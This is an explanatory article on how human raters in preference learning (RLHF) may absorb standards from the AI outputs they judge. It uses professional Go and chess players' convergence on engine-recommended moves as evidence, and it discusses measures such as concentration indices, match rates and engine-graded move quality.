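# When human evaluators learn their standards from the AI they evaluate

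## What it means for feedback to depend on the model

Preference learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgments of which outputs are better. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick one. These people are called raters, and a rater's *standard* is whatever makes one answer better than another in their view. The usual mathematics treats this standard as fixed and unaffected by the system. That assumption is false if raters learn their standards from the outputs they rate.

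Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about getting red wine out of a tablecloth. Answer A is three plain sentences. Answer B gives much the same advice under headings, with numbered steps and a warning about bleach. In her first week she picks A because it is quicker to read. Over the next six months she rates several thousand of the model's answers, most of them laid out like B. When she sees the same pair again, she picks B because A now looks unfinished to her. The model's answers have changed her idea of what a finished answer looks like, and her employer then trains the next model on her new choice.

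### From a choice to a training signal

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model until it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Next, they collect human comparisons of its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts the raters' preferences by giving each answer a single score. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and heavy optimization exploits its errors.

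*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and well-documented case at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted every remaining choice equally. The team deliberately let the workers interpret "helpful" for themselves. The workers therefore brought their own standards, and early in the project about 20 of them produced some 80% of the data.

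To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden strength r and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 higher and 88% if A scores 2 higher. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If many raters compare a single pair and a fraction p choose A, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of p, r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

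One round of feedback is rarely enough, because as the language model changes, its answers drift away from those the reward model was fitted on. Lambert describes collecting fresh comparisons on the current model's outputs as an important working assumption of the field. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on new models to 96,000 on older ones. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used 14 weekly batches with over a million comparisons in all. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 model versions, developed in under two years, for a line of chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators' choices were the main training signal. The developers tested the first seven versions only internally, and after the public launch in July 2024 they could add signals from real users. Anyone who stays with such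 a project reads a great deal of the system's output between one judgment and the next. Here, *exposure* means contact of this kind when it could change a person's standard.

### Exogenous and endogenous feedback

Feedback is *exogenous* when the rater's standard is independent of the system being judged, and *endogenous* when the system has changed that standard. Suppose a rater has spent months reading the system's output and now compares two fixed answers, A and B. Her feedback on this pair is endogenous if her probability of choosing A would be different if she had spent those months reading something else, and exogenous otherwise.

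New rounds of rating are therefore endogenous only when the model changes the raters' standards. A better model gives raters harder pairs to compare, but that alone doesn't change the standard they apply. Tiredness, new instructions or a change of workforce can also shift standards and labels, but these shifts are not endogenous because the model didn't cause them. (Criteria drift, in which grading itself changes a rater's criteria, is closely related and is covered in the studies of raters.) When the model changes raters' standards and developers then train it on the resulting judgments, the cycle is a *closed loop*.

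These cases are hard to tell apart in training records. Over the *Llama 2* batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply, which the developers attributed to better models producing two good answers at a time. That is plausible, but raters would also find more pairs hard to separate if they had come to accept the model's habits as the mark of a good answer. Bai and colleagues faced a similar puzzle when they measured smaller gaps between their models than in an earlier test. They thought the main reason was a change in how they sampled the answers. They added that the workforce might have changed, or that the workers' expectations might have, since these workers had mostly been talking to better models. To settle such a question, someone would have to show raters an old pair again. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a person's preferences among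 the field's open questions.

### What pooling does to a changed standard

In a hypothetical example, raters prefer A to B 70% of the time before exposure and 40% of the time after. A developer who does not know about the change pools equal numbers of labels from the two periods to train a reward model.

| Labels used | Share choosing A | Implied gap r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 70% | 0.85 |
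| After exposure | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both, pooled equally | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled gap of 0.20 implies a mild preference for A, which neither group has. The earlier raters had a clear preference for A, and the later ones lean toward B. A reward model that always ranks A higher matches 55% of the pooled labels, so the pair looks like an ordinary close call. But the reward model agrees with the raters' current preferences only 40% of the time.

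Optimization then enlarges the error. Training usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Under this penalty, the ideal trained model's odds of producing A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, the pooled gap multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7, while the gap from the later labels alone would multiply the odds of B over A by about 58.

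How long the mismatch lasts depends on how developers combine data from different rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data gathered so far. If the invented raters' data were pooled this way, with one round before exposure and the rest after it, all the same size, the share favoring A would be 55% after two rounds, 50% after three and 47.5% after four. The reward model would therefore start to rank B higher two rounds after the raters did. Meta used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a reward model. In the example, this training would push the language model toward B in round two, while the reward model still favored A.

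Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through the general case in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Standard practice assumes a stable target, one fixed probability that A beats B, and treats disagreement as noise around it. If raters judge in different states, the reward model is fitted to the average over those states. Independent shifts centered on the target average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains. The paper's hypothesis is about raters under stress, and it proposes a way to test this but has no rater data yet. The same algebra applies to exposure, where a common direction is if anything a greater concern because everyone on a project reads output from the same few models.

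*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when Bradley–Terry fitting leaves out a hidden circumstance of the judgment, it ranks answers by *Borda count*. This is roughly how often each answer beats the others, averaged over the circumstances. A rater's past exposure is one such circumstance. With more than two answers, the order of A and B can depend on which other answers were in the comparison set, so the ranking may not match that of any rater at any time.

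A developer who knew which labels came after exposure could fit them separately from the earlier ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that RLHF datasets usually lack this information. The datasets record the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes a rater's identifier, but seldom what the rater had read before.

### Four changes behind one number

Even with a perfect record of exposure, we could not tell what had changed. A fall from 70% to 40% could come from a change in what people choose, what they call good, how well they pursue the same goal, or the goal itself.

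Choices can change while stated standards stay the same. The rater may pick B because she is working fast and B looks like the answers that usually win, yet say that A is better if asked. Similarly, a Go professional may play a fashionable opening because every rival has prepared for it, while privately thinking the old one is just as good. Even at a single moment, choices are an imperfect guide to stated standards. The literature review in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings that ratings favor features nobody asked raters to judge. For instance, evaluators built to mimic human judgments favor longer responses, and people overestimate how factual assertive responses are.

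People can change what they call good without changing what they choose. The rater might start to criticize A for lacking structure but still pick it when she is in a hurry, just as a commentator can praise a style of play he never adopts.

A change in the rater's skill is different and often welcome, because it can make feedback more accurate even though the feedback is endogenous. Suppose the rater has always wanted a clean, undamaged tablecloth, and has learned from the model's answers that bleach can ruin colored cloth. Answer B includes this warning and answer A does not. Her later choice then better reflects what she wanted all along, and the early labels are the ones to discard.

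Or her goal may have changed. She used to want quick help and now wants an answer to look thorough, whether or not the cloth comes out any cleaner. No fact about stains shows that either goal is wrong, so a developer has to decide which one to serve. The formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), described later, combines beliefs, preferences and emotions into one changeable "cognitive state". This simplifies the mathematics but does not by itself distinguish a gain in knowledge from a change in what someone wants.

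Asking raters for their reasons helps to separate their choices from their stated standards. Separating skill from goals requires an *outside check*, a result that does not depend on anyone's judgment of quality. In the tablecloth example, someone would have to wash the tablecloth. Nobody runs such a check for most of what people ask a chatbot, and for a poem or a letter of condolence it is hard to say what the check would be.

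### Why Go and chess are informative

Board games have the check built in. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In chess, a player wins by trapping the opposing king, though many games between strong players are drawn. Professionals in both games now study with *engines*, programs that play the game and score positions and moves.

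A Go engine typically reports a win probability. If a player's chances are 54% with the engine's best move and 49% after the move actually played, that move lowered them by five percentage points. Chess engines traditionally measure positions in pawns. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, explain how the engine Stockfish 8 calculates its score. It builds a tree of possible continuations to a set depth and scores the positions at the ends for material, king safety, mobility and the like. Then it works backward, assuming that each side always makes its best reply. A score of +1.00 means that White's position is about as good as being one pawn ahead, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. In one of their examples, the engine scores the position at +0.95 if Black plays the recommended knight move. Black instead captured a pawn with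 the queen, which raised the score to +1.14 and so worsened Black's position by 0.19 pawns, or 19 centipawns.

These scores are worth taking seriously because the version of Stockfish in that study had an estimated Elo rating of about 3150, against 2872 for the world champion Magnus Carlsen in January 2020. The difference of 278 points would give the engine an expected score of roughly 83% against Carlsen, counting a draw as half a win. Elo ratings use the same formula as reward models, but in different units. By the conversion that Bai and colleagues use, one unit of reward gap is about 174 Elo points.

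Three features of the games make them useful for studying endogenous standards. First, strong engines arrived at known dates. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, after decades of gradual progress. The change in Go was abrupt, as programs were well short of professional strength until shortly before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Second, the records of most professional games include every move, both before and after strong engines arrived. Strittmatter and colleagues could draw on more than 100,000 chess moves from 97 tournaments, together with the time each player spent on them. Third, every finished game has a result that stays the same even if people's tastes change.

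Game results measure only how players compare with each other. When two professionals play, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if the whole profession improves together, the overall share of points stays the same. Researchers therefore use engine scores to measure absolute quality. But these scores come from a system that players learn from, and a player who has memorized the engine's moves will score well whether or not he understands them. The scores also don't cover everything that experts mean by good play. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng et al., 2026) notes that a program can check whether a piece attacks a square or a move is legal, while explanations of plans and positional ideas cannot be fully reduced to computation.

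Unlike raters, professional players study an engine on purpose, in order to win, and the rules fix that goal whatever the engine suggests. Raters absorb a model's habits as a by-product of paid work, and no rule fixes what a good answer is for. Game records are therefore much better evidence about changes in choice and skill than about changes in the goal, which preference learning is least protected against.

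## How professional Go and chess players changed their moves

In February 2017, the public release of a program called Leela gave professional Go players their first chance to study with one of the new engines. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol eleven months earlier, but DeepMind had not released it, so players could only study its games. Once they had engines of their own, they soon changed their openings. Chess players had already had engines stronger than themselves for twenty years, but they also changed their openings when a new type of engine appeared. These changes do not by themselves show that the new moves were stronger.

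### Corner patterns in Go

Go players usually begin near the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose territory. Over the centuries, they have worked out hundreds of standard sequences of moves and replies (*joseki*) that leave both sides about equally well off.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked how often professional Go players used each standard pattern from 2003 to 2021. They counted the first eight moves in one quarter of the board as a standard pattern if the two players alternated there. In an archive of 69,996 games by 1,714 players, they found 80,952 such patterns across 52,507 games. They then compared play before and after Leela's release, choosing that date because players could not consult AlphaGo.

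The pattern that became most popular after the release rose from almost 0% of play to 18.7%. The five most popular patterns before the release quickly fell out of use, and four of the five most popular patterns afterward had previously been rare. Such comparisons exaggerate the change, because a pattern chosen for its popularity in one period will usually look less popular in another. Measures of concentration avoid this problem because they use each year's most popular patterns.

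Choi and colleagues used two. The four-pattern concentration ratio adds up the shares of the year's four most common patterns. It stayed between about 8% and 13% from 2003 until Leela's release, then climbed as high as 37%. The Herfindahl index takes in every pattern, squaring each one's share s and adding the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is the chance that two corners picked at random from the same year followed the same pattern. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Its reciprocal is the effective number of patterns, so corner play was as concentrated as if professionals had chosen evenly among about 200 patterns before the release and about 20 afterward. Because the index squares each pattern's share of play, the most common patterns count disproportionately. A pattern with 18.7% of play contributes 0.035 on its own.

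The strongest players changed the most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of professionals in each year's rankings. Between 2003 and 2021, the ten leading patterns rose from 4.02% to 66.8% of play in the top tenth and from 2.48% to 52.6% in the bottom tenth. Until 2017, play had been about equally concentrated in the two groups.

The team's explanation for the gap is that an engine recommends moves without giving reasons, so it takes a very good player to work out why a pattern works and how to continue from it. Top players also had no human teachers stronger than themselves. But the gap would also appear if top players prepared harder or met well-prepared opponents more often. Game records don't show how long anyone spent with an engine, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

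The records also don't fully establish what caused the overall change. Every professional could get an engine at about the same time, so Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of players without one. They relied instead on the timing of the change. The concentration of corner play was flat for fourteen years before 2017 and then tripled, which makes a slow trend an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out other events around the same time. An improved AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master, won 60 straight games around the start of 2017, and anyone could copy its moves without opening an engine. Players could also have copied a few champions who used engines. In all of these cases the new patterns came from AI, but the records don't show how many professionals learned them from an engine and how many from each other.

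*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of ordinary players on an online chess platform, comes closer to a controlled comparison. It measured the diversity of openings just before and just after changes to the platform's features, then compared changes that affected players' access to AI feedback on their games with changes that didn't. This controls for slow trends and for any disruption common to all updates. Diversity fell with AI feedback. These players were amateurs, not professionals, but the result makes it harder to attribute the change in Go to coincidence.

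### Four centuries of openings

Go had been through several revolutions before this tenfold rise in concentration. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024.

Beheim's main measure uses only the first two moves of each game, Black's opening move and White's reply. These moves predict much about the ones that follow. When Beheim mapped 6,000 random games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, the games clustered by how they began. Allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are 16,902 possible pairs of first moves. The players in the archive used 256 of them, and eight pairs cover 90% of the games.

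To measure diversity, Beheim also calculated an effective number, but from entropy instead of squared shares, which gives rare moves more weight:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with pair i. For the whole archive D is 11.1, as if players had chosen evenly among about 11 openings. Later periods have far more games, so Beheim repeatedly drew samples of 100 games from each period to make them comparable.

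Players in Japan used much the same openings for hundreds of years, until young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen began trying radically different ones in the early 1930s. Diversity reached 25.7 in one five-year period before 1945. Most of the experiments died out after the Second World War. Diversity recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, but around 1985 one opening became so popular that it displaced many rarer ones. In this opening, both players start on the 4-4 points of neighboring corners, four lines in from each edge. Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

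After that match, the diversity of openings rose moderately. Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next, which jumped in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared. Judged by first moves, the change after AlphaGo was small compared with those of the 1930s and 1940s.

Beheim disagrees with Choi and colleagues less than their headline findings suggest, because they measured different parts of the opening. Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, which usually go into different corners, before any corner pattern has developed. If professionals kept those moves and replaced every corner sequence, that measure would not change, while the measures of Choi and colleagues could change completely. The records seem to show a milder version of this. Beheim's charts of the first seven moves also show some narrowing.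 After 2016, players used fewer branches of the 4-4 family, which they had greatly expanded in the internet years.

The upheaval in the corners was unusual for the 21st century. But Choi and colleagues' data begin in 2003, so their baseline is a calm stretch that leaves out both the 1930s and the shift of 1985. Neither study counted corner patterns in those earlier periods, so how the recent change compares with them is unknown.

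Professionals also deferred to authority long before engines. Beheim describes an eighth move in one opening that had been gaining popularity since the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, singled it out as poor, and it disappeared from professional play shortly afterward.

Beheim links the long decline in diversity to the way players are connected. Diversity peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and fell as many small groups of opponents merged into a few very large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on creativity among people and AI systems, concludes that blaming AI for convergence requires separating the effect of the model from that of the networks that spread its moves. This objection is strong for first moves, because their diversity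 declined before the engines arrived, but weaker for corner patterns. Online Go servers had connected players since the early 1990s, yet corner play did not become more concentrated until 2017. The networks may still explain why the new patterns spread so fast.

### New moves, and fewer of them

The loss of diversity in the corners seems to conflict with *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which found more novel moves in professional games after AlphaGo. Both findings can be true because novelty is measured against what people played in the past, while diversity is measured among people playing at the same time.

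In the invented example below, professionals play 100 corners a year.

| Year | What they play | New to the record | HHI | Effective number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten old patterns, 10 times each | 0% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | One new pattern 50 times, another 30 times, two old ones 10 times each | 80% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 3 | The same as in year 2 | 0% | 0.36 | 2.8 |

In year 2 novelty and concentration rise together, because everyone drops the old patterns for the same two new ones. In year 3 novelty falls back to zero because the new patterns are now part of the record, although nobody has returned to the old ones. A researcher who tracked only novelty would see a brief burst of creativity followed by a return to normal, and miss the lasting loss of variety.

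The jump in Beheim's divergence figure needs the same care, because the figure compares each year only with the one before. If all professionals had switched openings for good in 2018, the figure would have jumped that year and dropped back the next. Its return to the old level means that openings stopped changing so fast, not necessarily that the old ones came back. Better evidence for continuity is that professionals still use the same families of openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as finding more novelty, convergence on fewer patterns, and a period of rapid change in openings that later settled down.

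*AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describing how AlphaGo Zero trained. This later version learned without any human games. Over 40 days, it arrived at the corner patterns that people already played, then moved on to variations they had not known. Professionals studied these variations and made them the new norm. Beheim also takes the engines' independent arrival at familiar openings as a sign that human players had been on the right track. Players therefore had little reason to abandon their usual first moves, but they replaced many of their usual replies and took up moves they had long discouraged, such as an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point.

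### How often professionals match the engine

Researchers can also count how often a player's move is the engine's first choice. *PGD* (2022), which introduced a large dataset of professional Go games, found that this match rate rose steeply after 2016, most of all in the first 50 moves.

The most widely quoted match rates in 2026 were those of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin matched the engine on 37.5% of his moves, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to Michelle Kim's feature "AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think" (MIT Technology Review, February 27, 2026). *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is Korean for Go), so they describe play in about 2022.

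In a game of 250 moves, Shin would make 125, and about 47 of those would match the engine, compared with about 36 for an average player in the study. This gap alone is poor evidence that Shin copies more than others do. Two strong players often choose the same move independently, and some moves are so obviously necessary that nearly everyone finds them. The count also excludes moves that the engine rates almost as highly as its first choice, and it depends on which engine the researchers use and how long they let it calculate. The rise since 2016 is better evidence of influence, because a single engine can score games from before and after then.

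An overall match rate can also hide heavy imitation in the opening. Many players told Griffin's source that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions. If Shin matched the engine on all 25 of his moves in that stretch, he would reach 37.5% overall by matching it on only 22 of his other 100. That case is extreme, but it fits Choi and colleagues' finding that after Leela's release professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they could not prepare in advance. In the middle of the game there are too many possibilities for anyone to memorize, so players have to rely on their own judgment. Shin says he has to "follow the directions suggested by AI to some extent".

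*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* extends the record to 2026 and looks at whole positions instead of single moves. The researchers used KataGo, the engine that South Korean professionals use most, to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board. They then calculated how strongly the ownership of each point depended on the ownership of the others. They call the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix (its spectral radius) strategic tension. It is high when the outcome in one area would change the outcome in many others. Since the arrival of AI, professionals have maintained more of these interdependent positions, which makes their games more like the engines' own. This similarity was measured using KataGo's estimates, though, so it depends on an engine's evaluation of the positions.

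### A new kind of engine in chess

By 2017 chess professionals had been preparing with engines for many years. That year DeepMind's AlphaZero decisively beat the engine Stockfish in a 100-game match. Stockfish judged positions by rules that programmers had written, while AlphaZero used a neural network that had learned from games it played against itself. Players could not use AlphaZero, but the public project Leela Chess Zero followed its approach from 2018, and Stockfish later added a neural network too. Chess is therefore a case in which players who already trusted engines got new ones that judged positions differently.

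The best-known change is in how players use the pawns on the edge of the board. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) describes how White pushes the h-pawn, the one on the far right, up the board until it cramps the squares around Black's king. Black can do the same. The idea was old, but neural-network engines rated it much higher than earlier engines did. Older engines calculate concrete lines and can miss a disadvantage that takes effect only twenty moves later, while the newer ones judge such slow pressure well.

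This mattered especially in the Grünfeld, where Black places a bishop in front of the castled king and lets White build a large pawn center. The advancing h-pawn attacks the position around that bishop. Doknjas reports that one line with this advance became much more popular from 2019, as top players began to use the new engines widely. In another opening, older engines rated Black's position as satisfactory, but newer ones rated it much worse. The Russian grandmaster Alexander Grischuk played White's side against Hikaru Nakamura, in line with the newer evaluation. According to Doknjas, such differences between engines have led players to revise old lines in all the popular openings.

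Doknjas, a chess master who has written a book on the subject, bases his argument on selected games and the timing of the changes, and gives no counts comparable to those for Go. His examples are still informative because the rules of chess and the habit of consulting engines stayed the same. The main change was in the engines' assessments, and the players' choices changed with them.

As in Go, the change in chess was not in the very first moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared five centuries of human games with the program's training. Most early games began with the pawn in front of the king, and over time people spread their choices more evenly. AlphaZero instead narrowed its choices during training. It started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in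 three separate runs, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight moves. AlphaZero came to prefer largely the same moves that people already preferred, so a professional who followed it had little reason to start differently.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed chess experts, and 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style between players. The survey measured their perceptions, so confirming the change would require data from actual games.

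### Choosing against the engine

Shared preparation makes it harder to win. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes top players playing their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, in lines that both sides know to be equal. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were draws. Magnus Carlsen, who won that match in the faster tiebreak games, later stopped defending the title. He now promotes freestyle chess, which randomizes the starting position, making memorized openings nearly useless.

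Younger players have kept the normal starting position but begun to choose lines that engines rate slightly lower and opponents are less likely to know. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, with a line that engines had long rated as flawed. The live commentator, grandmaster Peter Leko, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself from then on, and lost. At the same event, Nakamura chose a weaker but little-studied line in a mainstream opening, and drew. The chess writer Peter Doggers told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were "going for surprises".

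None of this requires them to doubt the engine. Suppose a player expects 50% of the points from a well-known line. An obscure alternative would bring 47% against an opponent who knows the best replies, and 55% against one who doesn't. If q is the chance that the opponent knows them, the alternative is worth

0.47q + 0.55(1 − q),

which is more than 50% whenever q is below 0.625. The engine assumes the best reply every time, so its verdict corresponds to q = 1. A player can accept that verdict completely and still choose the other line.

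The advantage shrinks as a line becomes popular and rivals study it, so players have an incentive to play differently from one another. This incentive evidently did not stop Go professionals from converging in how they play the corners. Raters lack even this incentive, because no opponent benefits when their choices become predictable.

Shin Jin-seo gave a different reason for departing from the engine in July 2026, when he played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that KataGo's third move in the first game took him completely by surprise, and that he said everything he had prepared had come to nothing within two moves. He lost that game but won the next two. The Korean business daily 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that he said afterward he had played his own Go instead of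 imitating AI.

He had little chance of catching KataGo unprepared, as a chess player might catch a human opponent. The sample is two handicap games, and the account of them is his own. Testing that account would require comparing how often his moves matched the engine's in the game he lost and in the two he won. Even a low match rate would not show that his standard was independent of the engine's, because by then he had studied with KataGo every morning for years.

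## Whether players improved or only moved closer to the engine

After the new engines came out, professional Go players' moves began to score higher. But engines assign the scores, so the rise could come from a better understanding of the game or from memorizing what engines recommend.

### How an engine grades a move

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call their score the *Human-AI Gap*. At each point in a game between two people, they have an engine choose a move of its own. The engine then estimates the player's chance of winning after its move and after the move the player really made. The gap is the difference:

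gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning.

Suppose the engine estimates Black's chance of winning at 62% after its own move and 58.5% after the move Black chose. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, about the average in their data. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, a later paper by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and two other researchers, instead uses a *Decision Quality Index*, which is 100% minus this gap. Black's move would score 96.5%. Both measures carry more information than a match rate, which counts a move as a miss whether it lowers the chance of winning by 0.1 or 30 percentage points.

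The engine both supplies the ideal move and measures how far the player fell short of it. Shin and colleagues defend this by arguing that only a superhuman program has the authority to grade experts. Engines do beat every professional, so their choices are usually better moves. But V is roughly the chance of winning if both sides go on to play like the engine, and some of the engine's moves may work only with a long, exact follow-up that no person would find. A human might then win more often with the engine's second choice, even though copying the first earns the perfect score.

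A cheating case in the same paper shows that a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more skilled player. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game against a top player, and she confessed two months later. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her 51 others. Live cheating can't explain the general rise in professional scores, which began well before the pandemic moved tournaments online. But a player who memorizes the engine's moves at home and repeats them at the board would get the same scores.

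### The rise in Go

Shin and colleagues used the engine Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. They divided the games at March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and professionals could start studying its moves, and at October 2017, when Leela Zero was released as open-source software. Tools built on such engines soon followed, showing several candidate moves with the win probability and predicted continuation for each. Players could also try a move of their own and see how much it would lower their chance of winning.

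The gap hardly changed after the first date. After the second it fell markedly, almost entirely in the first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the engines' reasoning and not from AlphaGo's moves alone. "Reasoning" overstates what the engines provided, which was win probabilities and expected continuations without any explanation. The difference between the two dates could also be due to access. Players had a limited number of AlphaGo games to study, including 50 against itself that DeepMind released in May 2017. With Leela Zero, they could analyze any position they liked, including those from their own defeats.

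South Korea's military service provided something close to a control group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and conscripted players had little time to study and no powerful computer. Players who spent at least six months in the military while others were studying with AI showed no significant improvement. Relative to these conscripts, the other players' average gap shrank by 0.278 points after October 2017, with a standard error of 0.094. The estimate between the two dates was only 0.076, with a standard error of 0.133. Military service alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not fall significantly behind their peers.

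This is good evidence that access to engines mattered, but weaker evidence that players learned more from evaluations than from moves alone. Only the first estimate is clearly different from zero, but both are so uncertain that they may not differ from each other.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used an earlier starting date, the release of Leela in February 2017, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2025. They scored 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 professional games between 2015 and 2019. Before the release, the average move was 2.47 points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterward the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. The number of moves that were at least 10 points worse fell by a third.

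The gain was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and later reached as much as 1.3. Most of it therefore came after Leela Zero appeared, so the two studies agree more closely than their starting dates suggest.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether players had simply practiced more. Players did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than any professional. Players under 27 gained more than older ones, who were probably slower to take up the engines. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the same work, also compared countries. Interest in AlphaGo was much higher in China and South Korea than in Japan, and Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.230 to 0.315 points more per move than Japanese players.

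Together these comparisons leave little doubt that the engines caused the rise, but it is less clear what the players learned. Choi and colleagues treat the growing share of moves that match the engine's top suggestion as confirmation that players learned from it. Professionals can't consult an engine during a game, so a match suggests that they remembered something, but this could be a principle or a sequence of moves. Younger players' match rate rose 3.1 percentage points more than older players' when only the engine's first choice counted, and only 1.8 points more when any of its top five suggestions did. The team sees this as convincing evidence of learning because players would study the best move most closely, but players who memorized first choices would produce the same pattern.

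*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* has the longest record, with more than 5.8 million Go moves from 1950 to 2021. It covers the first 60 moves of each game and uses KataGo as the judge. Decision quality stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Overall play could have improved during the flat period, because the analysis adjusts for each player's own average and would miss progress that came from stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans. The later rise appears with either Leela Zero or KataGo as judge, so it isn't specific to one program. But both engines learned by playing against themselves, and they may misjudge some of the same positions.

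The paper's title credits novelty. The paper defines a game's novel move as the first one that makes the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in the archive, so each game has just one. Before the engines, professionals' novel moves scored 0.61 points below their other moves. Afterward, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so novel moves were only 0.09 points behind.

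But one move in 60 can't raise an average much. From these figures, novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the total gain. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by taking players into positions they handled better, but the paper leaves that possibility to future research.

### Slower progress in elite chess

Nothing as dramatic happened in chess. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) looked for two expected waves of improvement, one in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet reached home computers, and another in the late 2010s, when neural-network engines arrived. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65. Including their opponents' moves, this gave them 11.6 million moves to score with Stockfish 16. They skipped the first ten moves of each game, which players at this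 level know by heart, and everything after move 60.

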